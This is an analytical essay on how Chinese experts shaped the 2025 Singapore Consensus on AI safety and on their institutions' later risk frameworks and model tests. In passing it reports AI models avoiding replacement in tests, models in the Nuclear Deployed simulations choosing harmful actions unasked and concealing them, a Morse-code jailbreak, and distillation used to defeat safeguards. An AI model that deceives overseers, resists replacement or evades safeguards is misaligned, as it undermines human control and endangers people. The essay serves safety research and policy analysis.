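These public statements are weak evidence that Zhang argued for thresholds in Singapore and Xue for research on loss of control. People choose their subject to suit the occasion, and a scholar who talks to a party newspaper about developing countries may have discussed something else at a technical workshop. The London statement came a year after the conference and responded to cyber capabilities that frontier models had gained by then. Zhang may have cared less about those capabilities in April 2025.

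Earlier statements don't have that problem, but most of them were joint. A signature shows that Xue or Zhang accepted a text, not that he proposed any particular part of it. The *Science* paper had about 25 authors, so either of them may have written very little of it.

The overlap between the two groups makes it even harder to attribute a priority to the Chinese contributors. Six of the eight members of the Expert Planning Committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement before the conference: Bengio, Russell, Song, Tegmark, Xue and Zhang. If the consultation draft included tests for dangerous capabilities, any of the six could have put them there, and probably none of the others would have objected. The earlier statements are good evidence that Xue and Zhang would have welcomed such research, but much weaker evidence that the Singapore Consensus includes it because of them.

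A priority would be easier to trace to one Chinese contributor if that person had argued for it before the conference and the Western planners had not. Zeng's point about giving superintelligence a reason to protect people comes closest. Neither the research challenges in the *Science* paper nor IDAIS's summaries of its first three statements include it. If the Singapore Consensus included research on that question, Zeng would be a plausible source. He was not on the committee that wrote the draft, so he would have had to raise it in his comments or at the meeting.

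## What the text shows they contributed, accepted and left vague

The Singapore Consensus has no research task on giving superintelligence a reason to protect people, which would have been the clearest sign of Zeng Yi's influence. It does cite him on a related subject. There is no record of who proposed what, so the text links ideas to particular people mainly through its 148 references. Counting the Chinese research among them gives a rough measure of how much of it went into the document.

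### Chinese research among the references

A work counts as Chinese here if at least one author worked at an institution in mainland China when it came out. Institutions in Hong Kong don't count. Works with several entries are counted once, which reduces the 148 entries to 142 works (the International AI Safety Report, for example, has three entries).

Six of these clearly meet the rule. Zeng co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote the 2024 paper in *Science*. Two more come from Zeng's group, and the fifth is the technical report on DeepSeek's V3 model. The sixth is *AI Alignment*, a 2023 survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues, most of whom were at Peking University.

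Another six works very probably qualify, but the reference list gives no affiliations, so this judgment rests on where their authors usually worked. The drafters mostly cite these works for single technical points. They cite one, with authors at Tencent, for the example of a model that gave bomb-making instructions when users wrote in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Another, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is about hidden triggers, which can help to identify a model. Huang Minlie co-wrote a third, on models that learn to mislead the people who rate their answers. The remaining three are about self-critique as a way to supervise very capable systems, the reliability of models that look up documents, and trustworthy AI in general.

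At least twelve of the cited works, or about 8 per cent, have a Chinese co-author. That is roughly half the Chinese contributors' share of the Consensus's own author list. Twelve is a minimum because the drafters shortened long author lists, so a Chinese co-author in the middle of one is easy to miss. Names are also an unreliable guide. The "Zeng, Y." listed on a paper about fine-tuning is a different Yi Zeng from the Consensus contributor and worked at Virginia Tech.

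Eight of the fifteen Chinese contributors appear to have work in the list: Xue, Zhang, Zeng, Huang, Fan Jinyu, Dai Juntao, Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng. Dai, Tse and Ng co-wrote Ji and colleagues' survey.

Four of the twelve works are among the document's main sources. The drafters write that they drew on the International AI Safety Report and thirteen other agendas and frameworks. The thirteen include the *Science* paper, Ji and colleagues' survey, and *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a survey by Li, Qi and colleagues.

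It is hard to say what the two surveys added. The drafters name them and the *Science* paper as sources but never cite them again. Ji and colleagues organise the field around robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. All four have counterparts in the Singapore Consensus, but they are also common headings in AI safety. *Trustworthy AI* calls for a shift from performance-driven to trust-driven AI, and the drafters likewise wanted research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Li, Qi and colleagues accept that the shift may slow development and make it more expensive in the short run, whereas the drafters present trust as a way to give innovation more room.

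The thirteen frameworks include documents from British and American government bodies and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but none from a Chinese ministry or company. The chapter on risk assessment has the same gap. The drafters write that existing regulations and company commitments require such assessments, but their examples are the EU's AI Act, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could have included Chinese examples, because a study they cite elsewhere, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), mentions voluntary safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers had signed. Either no Chinese contributor suggested adding these commitments, or the drafters did not adopt the suggestion.

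### Zeng Yi on AI systems as autonomous entities

The best candidate for a Chinese contribution is one sentence near the end, in the section on societal resilience. There, the Singapore Consensus calls for research on how institutions and norms can adapt as AI systems come to act as autonomous entities and perhaps gain recognition as such. Of the three works cited, two are from Zeng's group and the third, labelled "Long", is missing from the reference list.

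One of Zeng's works sets out principles for symbiosis between natural life and "living" AI. The other is listed in the references as *Redefining Superalignment*. Its later version, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), argues that people can't simply impose their values on a superintelligence. Current methods have people or weaker models correct a stronger model, but a system far more intelligent than its supervisors could deceive them and might have no motive to go on learning from them.

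Zeng and colleagues combine two approaches. External oversight would use automated tests to find where a system's values differ from people's and explain why, and people would make the final decision. "Intrinsic" alignment would give the system a sense of self and empathy, so that it would work out people's intentions and put their well-being first without explicit instructions. The group thinks both are necessary because a system that understands other minds well can use that ability to help people or to manipulate them. They also expect human values to change as people and AI systems adapt to each other.

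Hardly any of this is in the Singapore Consensus. It has one sentence on how society might adapt to autonomous AI, and its chapters on development and control have nothing on empathy, a sense of self, or values that people and machines shape together.

The citations also don't prove that Zeng proposed the sentence. The writing coordinators may already have known his work, or they may have written the sentence first and looked for references afterwards. Another participant may have raised the subject. The consultation draft could show whether the sentence was there before the meeting, but no public copy exists.

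The timing makes it more likely that his group was involved. The second paper appeared in April 2025, the month of the conference, so few outsiders would have had time to discover it. Zeng and Fan, who both co-wrote the retitled version, were contributors. A paper on scalable oversight from Max Tegmark's group at MIT also came out that April. Three of its four authors were contributors, and the drafters cite it twice. Contributors apparently suggested their own new work. Zeng or Fan probably suggested at least the citation, though someone else may have suggested the research topic.

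### Monitoring and tracking chips

The references are less useful for the passages where Chinese and American interests could clash. For those, the main evidence is the wording the Chinese contributors allowed to appear under their names. The drafters aimed for "broad consensus", which doesn't require unanimity, so a contributor may have disliked a sentence without trying to change it. Xue and Zhang had more opportunity to object than the others because they helped prepare the draft.

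Chips are the most obvious case. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could show the provider of computing power who is running what, where and on what scale, and could block or halt a job that fails an authentication check. In a separate passage, the Singapore Consensus calls for research and intelligence work on where AI chips end up, including illegally held chips. The stated purpose is to assess the risk of malicious and irresponsible use and to direct resources towards beneficial use.

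The Singapore Consensus does not specify under whose law a chip would be illegal. The most important restrictions on AI chips at the time were American export controls. Bucknall and colleagues describe these as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI by restricting China's access to the most advanced semiconductors. A Chinese laboratory that obtained a restricted chip through a middleman could be involved in a breach of American law without breaking Chinese law.

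The source for hardware-enabled mechanisms is even closer to this dispute. It is a 2024 working paper from RAND, an American research organisation that also had a researcher among the contributors. According to its subtitle, the paper covers technical ways to exempt items that would otherwise fall under two export control categories. An exemption could appeal to Chinese buyers, since they might be able to get a chip with built-in limits when they can't get an unrestricted one. But they would then depend on equipment that works on a foreign government's terms.

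Both countries could also gain from the research. If they ever agreed to limit AI development, China could use the same mechanisms to check American laboratories. Xue, Zeng, Zhang and Lu Chaochao had already asked for research on verification at the Venice dialogue in 2024. On verifying international agreements, the drafters cite "Brundage", another citation missing from the reference list. It probably refers to a 2020 report on verifiable claims about AI that Tse co-wrote. Some Chinese contributors therefore had their own reasons to support this work, and it is unlikely that they simply overlooked the passage. They accepted research that could help enforce American export controls, but did not endorse the controls.

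### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. The Singapore Consensus first describes it as useful because it can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one that runs on modest hardware, and gives DeepSeek as its example.

They then describe the same technique as a threat. A malicious user can question a closed model, whose owner keeps its parameters private, and train a copy on the answers, giving it some of the original's capabilities. Attackers can also practise on the copy until they find inputs that defeat the original's safeguards. The drafters call for interfaces that detect and handle "unwanted distillation", and for ways of generating answers that are less useful as training material. They concede that current techniques can't prevent distillation at scale without making the model perform considerably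 worse.

Distillation is "unwanted" when the owner of the original model objects to it, and most of the leading closed models were American. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Methods that stop distillation could therefore protect an American company's commercial lead as well as its safeguards. The drafters mention neither the accusation nor the commercial interest. By leaving the passage in, the Chinese contributors accepted a research goal that could slow Chinese developers. But Chinese companies with closed models would benefit from the same methods, and the attacks the drafters describe are a real security problem.

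The Chinese contributors conceded less on open-weight models. The Singapore Consensus sees major limitations in the current safeguards for these models, but it doesn't conclude that developers should keep their most capable models closed, and it proposes no delay, licence or limit on release. Keeping those models closed would have been a large concession at a time when DeepSeek was publishing its models' parameters. The paper calls for better safeguards and for ways to identify a model after release, such as watermarks in its parameters, although it says that people can get around them. The London statement, which Zhang signed a year later, was stricter.

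### Loss of control and superhuman systems

The Singapore Consensus distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI. They may gradually hand control over, or AI systems may undermine the measures that keep them in check. To assess the risk, researchers would measure whether a system can plan and act on its own, evade oversight, persuade people, acquire money and computing power, carry out cyberattacks and do AI research. They would also study how often it uses these abilities against its developers' wishes. The Consensus notes that some systems have already used them this way in test scenarios, for instance to avoid being replaced, but were too limited to cause a real loss of control.

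They also quote a well-known statement by company heads and researchers that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The fifteen therefore have their names on a text that treats extinction as a possibility to take seriously but does not claim it is likely. Xue, Zhang and Zeng had said the same before. For the other twelve, this may be the strongest text on the subject that carries their names.

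The proposals for controlling superhuman systems start from the principle that humans should ultimately remain in control. One is to use an AI without goals of its own as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action violates safety rules, and reject the action if the risk is too high. Others are secure containment and corrigibility, meaning that an authorised user can change a system's goals or shut it down. The Singapore Consensus also cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the thing it controls. If that holds for AI, there are systems that people couldn't control even in principle.

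The drafters list scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation among the priorities for controlling very capable systems. In the retitled version of their paper, Zeng and colleagues see fundamental flaws in both as ways to align a superintelligence. These positions are in tension, but Zeng could accept the research without expecting it to be enough. His group also wants external oversight, and the drafters admit that some of these techniques might not work on superhuman systems. The Consensus does not include Zeng's alternative.

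Chips and distillation divide the US and Chinese governments, but both have an interest in avoiding loss of control of AI. The disagreement about loss of control is mainly among experts, over how likely it is. National interests would matter when someone had to decide who the "authorised user" is, which the Singapore Consensus does not discuss.

### Questions the drafters left open

The Singapore Consensus lists "technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" among the things for researchers to develop, but doesn't set any. In its example of help with cyberattacks, the risk only "may be considered" unacceptable, and it doesn't specify how much help would be too much or who would decide. The Beijing statement, which Xue, Zeng and Zhang had signed, was much more specific.

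The Singapore Consensus reports that experts disagree about loss of control and treats this as a reason to develop better methods of risk assessment. It does not specify what evidence would settle the disagreement, or how much of a research budget the risk deserves in the meantime.

The Singapore Consensus is even vaguer on "ethical and legal alignment". It raises the questions of how developers can ensure that a system's specification respects "relevant legal frameworks and ethical principles", and how autonomous systems can learn to follow the law. It names no legal system, although the answers would differ greatly between countries. A chatbot that follows Chinese rules on political speech would refuse requests that are legal in the United States. Contributors from both countries could therefore agree that AI should obey the law while having different laws in mind.

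The Singapore Consensus calls the problem of ethical disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable" and looks for ways to manage it that people will accept. It mentions voting, which many institutions use, but doesn't say who would vote on the behaviour of a system with users in many countries, or whether a government could overrule the result.

Some of this openness is deliberate. The Singapore Consensus says that authors in the field use incompatible definitions and that its glossary only covers its own usage. It defines alignment as making AI meet intended "behaviour, goals, and values" and adds that current work mostly concerns behaviour. An engineer who tests outputs and Zeng, who wants AI to have moral motives, can both accept this wording without adopting the other's view.

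### Areas of mutual interest

The drafters' answer to rivalry is the area of mutual interest. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. In the body of the document they apply the label to four things:

- carefully defined risk thresholds;
- some research on dangerous capabilities, such as a warning that a new system could help criminals worldwide;
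- records of serious AI incidents and the infrastructure for collecting them;
- assessments of how well risk-management frameworks work.

The drafters add that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share. According to the introduction, all three chapters contain areas of mutual interest, but two of the four examples are in the chapter on risk assessment and two are in the one on control. The chapter on trustworthy development has none. The drafters also don't label chip monitoring, unwanted distillation, safeguards for open-weight models or the control of superhuman systems as areas of mutual interest. They don't claim to have marked every case, but the pattern suggests that they did not expect rivals to share work on these topics readily.

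The Singapore Consensus takes the concept from a study by Bucknall and colleagues. Five of the study's 22 authors also contributed to the Consensus, including Yoshua Bengio, a member of the Expert Planning Committee, and Sören Mindermann, one of the writing coordinators. None of the 22 is listed at a Chinese institution. The study does mention that verification came up as a subject for cooperation at the Venice dialogue, whose statement four of the Chinese contributors signed, so Chinese views reached the study indirectly at best.

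Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties recognise common goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. In these terms, the Singapore Consensus mostly supports coordination. For example, laboratories in Beijing and California could work on the same open problem without exchanging code. Collecting incident reports jointly would be collaboration and require more trust.

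The study looks at what could go wrong when rivals cooperate. In one precedent from the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides gained from preventing accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of AI safety against four risks. Their ratings are informed judgements based on examples and earlier research, not on an experiment.

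| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Gives a rival an advantage | Exposes sensitive information | Creates opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
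| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols rank highest because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. They can still become political, since states and companies use international standards to promote their own interests. Verification ranks nearly as high, but a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. The proposed remedy is to develop such tools in the open and pay people to find flaws. Inspectors in a data centre might also learn about its equipment and security.

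Evaluations are riskier. Testers try to get the best possible performance from a model to find out what it can do, and their techniques may also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling a language model to think step by step helps testers but also makes the model better at many tasks. Tests for cyber or biological capabilities may reveal expert knowledge that a government wants to keep secret. Shared infrastructure is also risky because a partner could misuse computing power meant for safety research.

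The Singapore Consensus cites this study for more than the study supports. The Consensus names certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising subjects for cooperation. The first two fit the study's findings, but the study considers evaluations one of the harder areas. The citation is partly defensible, because the Consensus limits its claim to some evaluations and warns about sensitive methods, and the study treats tests for bias or false content as fairly safe to share. But the evaluations that the Consensus marks as an area of mutual interest concern dangerous capabilities, where the risk of exposing secrets is greatest. Its example works best as a warning between governments, with the test methods kept secret.

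The drafters cite Bucknall and colleagues for the claim that developers would find it in their own interest to share. That doesn't follow, because Bucknall and colleagues asked whether sharing would be dangerous and explicitly did not investigate the specific benefits of cooperation in each area. A company may keep its incident records secret to avoid embarrassment even if publishing them would not be dangerous.

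The word "verification" also means different things in the two texts. In the Singapore Consensus it means showing that a system meets its specification. In the study it includes checking whether a state keeps to an international agreement, perhaps by inspecting data centres. A Chinese contributor could accept verification as an area of mutual interest in the first sense and reject it in the second.

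### Whether the open wording hides disagreement

A critic has good reason to suspect that the open wording conceals disagreement. The Singapore Consensus is precise where no government has much at stake, such as on how few training steps it takes to remove a model's safeguards, but vague about which chips are illegal, which law an AI should follow and which capability should stop a release. Lack of knowledge does not explain all of this vagueness, since three of the Chinese contributors had already signed specific red lines.

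The document also doesn't rank its research priorities. It calls for faster investment in safety research but, unlike the *Science* paper, gives no figure. Someone who cares mainly about deepfakes and someone who fears extinction could both sign it without giving anything up. On this view, the participants agreed on little more than a list of subjects.

Defenders of the document can reply that a research agenda is supposed to contain open questions. Measurements of AI risk were so imprecise that a numerical threshold would have been arbitrary and easy for developers to dispute. The scientists in Singapore also had no authority to set limits for companies or states, and policy was outside their scope. The document openly reports how far expert opinion differs on loss of control. People who expect different answers can still benefit from agreeing on what to study, as long as they would accept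 each other's results.

The reply is convincing for thresholds and loss of control. Better tests could show how much a model helps an attacker, and experiments could reduce experts' disagreement about whether AI systems will escape human control. The reply is much less convincing for chips, distillation and legal alignment. No experiment can establish whose export rules make a chip illegal, when a company may forbid others to train on its model's answers, or which country's law a chatbot should obey. Even if researchers built every tool the drafters ask for in these areas, the two governments would still disagree about how to use them.

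## Risk assessment work by their institutions since April 2025

The Singapore Consensus asked researchers to develop risk thresholds but set none. In July 2025, less than three months after the conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with thresholds, and the laboratory reported testing 18 models against it. Four of the fifteen Chinese contributors worked at these two organisations. The main idea behind the thresholds predated the conference, so the timing does not show that the conference led to the framework.

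### How to recognise influence

The conference can't have prompted research that the contributors' institutions already had under way before 26 April 2025. Newer research on a priority in the Singapore Consensus suggests influence only if it also refers to the Consensus. Even then, the reference doesn't prove influence, because researchers often cite a document to show that a problem they had already chosen is important, and people who contributed to the document have an extra reason to mention it.

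The test can also miss real influence, because a researcher may have brought a new idea home from Singapore and never cited the Consensus for it. A paper published in July may have been planned in January, so some work that appears to match the Consensus is probably baseline work. Ideas may also have passed from the laboratories into the Consensus, since staff at a laboratory already studying thresholds had a reason to ask for thresholds to be included.

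### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds date back at least to *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024), a paper that the laboratory names as a guide for its later tests. The title refers to a 45-degree line on a graph of capability against safety, along which the two grow at the same pace. The paper uses "red line" for extreme risks and adds a "yellow line" as an early warning that a model is approaching them. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while developers of models above it have to test more rigorously and provide stronger assurances of safety.

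The paper presents the yellow line as an extension of existing safety policies, such as those of the American company Anthropic. The idea therefore had a source outside the Singapore process and was in print four months before the conference.

Version 1.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, developed by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring, while yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For red-zone models, developers should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough.

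Risk assessment under the framework combines three factors. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including who they are and what oversight exists. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a flaw in the model. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. A model that can find software flaws is therefore a smaller risk in a company with a few vetted users than in an app that anyone can open.

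### The tests of July 2025

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) posted the results of the first tests on 22 July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Lu Chaochao is a co-author, so at least some of Lu's work is technical. They tested 18 models in seven risk areas and closed the evaluation on 10 July, nine weeks after the Singapore Consensus came out. That is very little time to design and run so many tests, so the project had probably started before the conference. Their introduction places the work among earlier publications by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, but does not mention the Singapore Consensus.

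Thirteen of the 18 models were open-weight and five were proprietary. Eight came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, nine from the American companies Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one from the French company Mistral. None was the laboratory's own. Chen and colleagues included reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, to find out whether better reasoning brings particular risks.

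They first tested general ability. Scores on GAIA, a test of practical multi-step tasks, ranged from 4.9 for the smallest Llama model to 61.2 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

To rate biological risk, Chen and colleagues considered someone who is trying to make a biological weapon but lacks the skill to get a difficult laboratory procedure to work. A model that finds the error would lower that barrier, so they tested whether the models could diagnose faults in laboratory protocols. A second test measured the models' knowledge of hazardous biology, their reasoning about it, and whether they refused inappropriate requests, since reliable refusals make a knowledgeable model harder to misuse.

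On a six-step scale, they put troubleshooting at two and hazardous biological knowledge at three. For biological and chemical risks, they could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and they wanted more detailed threat modelling before claiming more.

| Risk area | What the tests covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking challenges and autonomous attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
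| Biological and chemical risks | Troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Most models possibly in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changes of opinion after a dialogue with the model | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Uncontrolled AI research | AI development that escapes its developers' intentions | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

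In the other two areas, strategic deception and self-replication, most models were in the green zone and some reasoning models in the yellow zone. Collusion has no rating because it depends on how several systems interact, and the zones only relate a model's capabilities to its risk.

No tested model crossed a red line in any area, but tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous capability. The selection also left out some of the strongest models available in July 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

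The zones are also rather coarse. Chen and colleagues found that newer models had gradually lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. Every model stayed below the yellow line for cyber offence, so a developer who looked only at the zone would have missed the decline in that area. For persuasion, most models are past the yellow line, so developers can't use it to decide which ones need attention first, although the number of crossings may simply reflect a widespread risk.

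### Versions 1.5 and 2.0

Shanghai AI Lab describes version 1.5 of the framework as an incremental update. The accompanying test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), describes changes in five risk areas. Lu is again an author. The acknowledgements include Wang Jingren, the policy researcher missing from the Singapore Consensus author list, but don't specify Wang's contributions.

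The laboratory added 17 harder scenarios to PACEbench, its set of tests for autonomous cyberattacks. Harder scenarios are useful because a test that nearly every model passes can't measure further progress. To reduce risk as well as measure it, the laboratory also introduced a contest between an attacking and a defending side that aims to repair software vulnerabilities automatically. It reports that layered defences made models safer without reducing their core capabilities.

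Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. It has separate red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion, and loss of control. Its process is to identify risks and set thresholds, then analyse the risks, compare them with the thresholds, mitigate them, and assign responsibility.

The versions published since the conference address several Singapore Consensus priorities, especially thresholds and dangerous capabilities. They count as matching work built on a baseline idea. The laboratory would probably have continued its work on thresholds without the Singapore conference.

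### A framework for open-weight models

The clearest example of work citing version 2.0 is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., November 2026), which adapts it to open-weight models. Concordia AI wrote the paper with Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI. Brian Tse is the first-named contributor, and Kwan Yee Ng commented on the draft.

Many safeguards in version 2.0, such as checking customers' identities or filtering what users ask, work only while the developer controls access to the model, so they stop working once its parameters are public. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should reach a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

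Tse and colleagues also want developers to test what a capable attacker could turn the model into. Ordinary tests question the model as released, which shows only the minimum it can do. In a tampering test, evaluators retrain or otherwise modify the model to find its maximum performance in a dangerous field. They would also compare the model with existing models and tools, because a release that offers an attacker nothing new adds little risk. They concede that many small increases in risk can add up, even when each release looks acceptable.

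Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, societal resilience, to the three used to judge risk in the 2025 tests. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. In their scheme, a model crosses a threshold when the danger from the other three factors exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences but not in one without them.

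This is difficult to apply to an open-weight model, because its developer releases it everywhere at once. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society" but don't say whether a model released to many societies should be judged by the least resilient one. They also recommend judging the four factors together instead of testing each separately. Two developers could follow the framework carefully and still disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

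They are also not entirely consistent about loss of control. They leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but they adopt version 2.0's red line for it. A developer could reasonably read this as applying the usual limit without lowering it for open-weight models.

Societal resilience is the topic most likely to show influence from Singapore. The 2025 Consensus covered it at the end of the control chapter. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives it a separate chapter, with sections on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 edition in their passage on resilience, but they also cite *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, so they had an earlier source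 for the subject.

The other citations are less informative. Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 edition, alongside other reports, for the claims that dual-use risks are urgent, that an open-weight model cannot be recalled, and that flaws in one base model spread to many products. These were familiar concerns in AI safety. None of the citations is to the 2025 edition, so they are at best indirect evidence of what the April 2025 conference achieved.

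Stephen Casper, one of the writing coordinators of the 2025 Singapore Consensus, gave feedback on the open-weight framework, which cites several papers he co-wrote. His advice and research could have influenced Tse and colleagues independently of the Consensus.

### Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models

Concordia AI also tracks how risks change over time through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, whose first report covered models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. Concordia explained in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that developers' assessments of their own models lack standardisation and independent verification, while occasional outside tests don't track changes. The platform matches the Singapore Consensus, which raises a similar concern about standards, but Concordia's announcement doesn't cite it.

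Concordia scores models for capability and safety, and calculates a risk index in each of four domains. Over the year, the highest index any model had reached rose 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyber offence and 17 per cent for chemical risks.

These figures track the highest risk index recorded so far, so they can't fall, and a single new model can raise them. The GPT and Claude families kept a low index in all four domains, while Grok's rose sharply for loss of control and the Hunyuan family's, from Tencent, rose steeply for biological risks. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early peaks in the cyber, biological and chemical domains and then improved. The announcement gives no formula for the index, so it is hard to judge how much worse a 50 per cent rise is in practice.

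Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe, and most of the models with the worst combinations of high capability and low safety were reasoning models. This agrees with the laboratory's July results, where only certain reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication. Open-weight and proprietary models generally had similar scores, although the most capable models were mostly proprietary.

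Over one year, the top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities and from 25 to 40 on a set of hacking challenges. These gains are compatible with the July finding that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, since a capability can grow fast and still be below a threshold. But growth this fast meant the finding was likely to go out of date quickly.

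Four models, including o4-mini, did better than human experts at troubleshooting biology laboratory protocols. Chen and colleagues had also tested o4-mini, and they rated troubleshooting as a smaller risk than hazardous knowledge. The comparison with experts is a reason to re-examine that rating, though it could still be right, because finding faults in a written protocol is only part of laboratory work.

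Safeguards varied widely between developers. Concordia tested models with 31 jailbreaking methods, which try to get a model to break its safety rules. Higher scores mean stronger safeguards. Only 40 per cent of models scored above 80, and a fifth scored below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 throughout. On a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do.

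The later reports were more worrying. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could come from changes to the platform, because the new figures followed the release of version 2.0.

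### Experiments and benchmarks from Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's group

Xu Wei, Xu Rongwu and Li Xiaojian studied catastrophic decisions by AI agents in *Nuclear Deployed*, a paper that appeared in early 2025, before they contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* identifies Xu Wei as vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. The three names are too common to identify them alone, but a shared paper from the right university makes a coincidence unlikely. All three were probably technical contributors.

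The researchers ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 language models faced crises, such as a war or a pandemic, where being helpful, avoiding harm and being honest could conflict. Many models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to conceal them. Models with stronger reasoning often posed a higher risk.

*Nuclear Deployed* shows that testers can't assume a model is safe just because nobody has asked it to do harm. As a simulation, it can't show how often a model would do harm unasked in real use, where people might check the model's decisions and a crisis would look different. The Singapore Consensus later asked for research on such tendencies, which it calls propensities. *Nuclear Deployed* is baseline work, and the team behind it may have brought the subject to Singapore.

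Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua published *Agent-SafetyBench*, a set of tests for the safety of AI agents, in December 2024. It is also a baseline for the work since April 2025, and it fits Huang's interest in automated testing, which Huang had planned to speak about that year.

In February 2026, Zeng Yi's group published its own benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a framework for evaluating and governing frontier risks. Zeng and Fan Jinyu are among its 21 authors, 20 of whom list Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as an affiliation. The Singapore Consensus listed Fan under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the 2026 paper gives Fan's affiliations as Zeng's institute, a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and an organisation called Long-term AI.

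*ForesightSafety Bench* matches the Singapore Consensus's request for better benchmarks. Zeng was already running a laboratory for safe AI when he went to Singapore, so his interest in the subject predates the conference.

### Where the institutions did little

The institutions' work is spread unevenly over the seven subsections on risk assessment in the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

| Subsection | Related work | Type |
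|---|---|---|
| Audit techniques and benchmarks | Thresholds, *Agent-SafetyBench*, *ForesightSafety Bench* | Baseline and matching |
| Impact assessment and forecasting | Persuasion tests, Concordia AI's trend reports | Matching |
| Secure evaluation infrastructure | A recommendation in the open-weight framework | Citing the 2026 edition |
| System safety assessment | Collusion tests | Matching |
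| Measurement science | Very little | None |
| Dangerous capabilities and propensities | Cyber, biological and chemical tests, *Nuclear Deployed* | Baseline and matching |
| Loss-of-control risk | Deception and self-replication tests, Concordia AI's monitoring | Matching |

The institutions produced many measurements but little research on how good those measurements are. Chen and colleagues used standard settings for their general ability tests and worked with Inspect AI, an open-source testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, and the OpenCompass platform. Shared tools make it easier for others to repeat a test, but they don't show whether a score predicts what a model will do outside it.

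Concordia's results on biological safeguards differed widely between two benchmarks. On one, 40 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of harmful requests, but only 15 per cent of models did so on the other. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure refusal of dangerous biological requests, yet a regulator who required a refusal rate of 80 per cent would pass far more models using the first than the second. Research on measurement would have to explain the difference and determine which result better reflects real misuse.

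Secure access for outside auditors also got little attention. The Singapore Consensus called for ways to let evaluators test a model without seeing its parameters, and to keep developers from seeing which tests the evaluators ran. Tse and colleagues recommended that auditors of open-weight models get full access to the models' parameters and internal workings, but they did not build a system for providing that access securely. One reason for the limited attention may be that most of the models in the July 2025 tests were open-weight. Chinese researchers can download and examine these models without asking the developer, which they can't do with closed or unreleased models.

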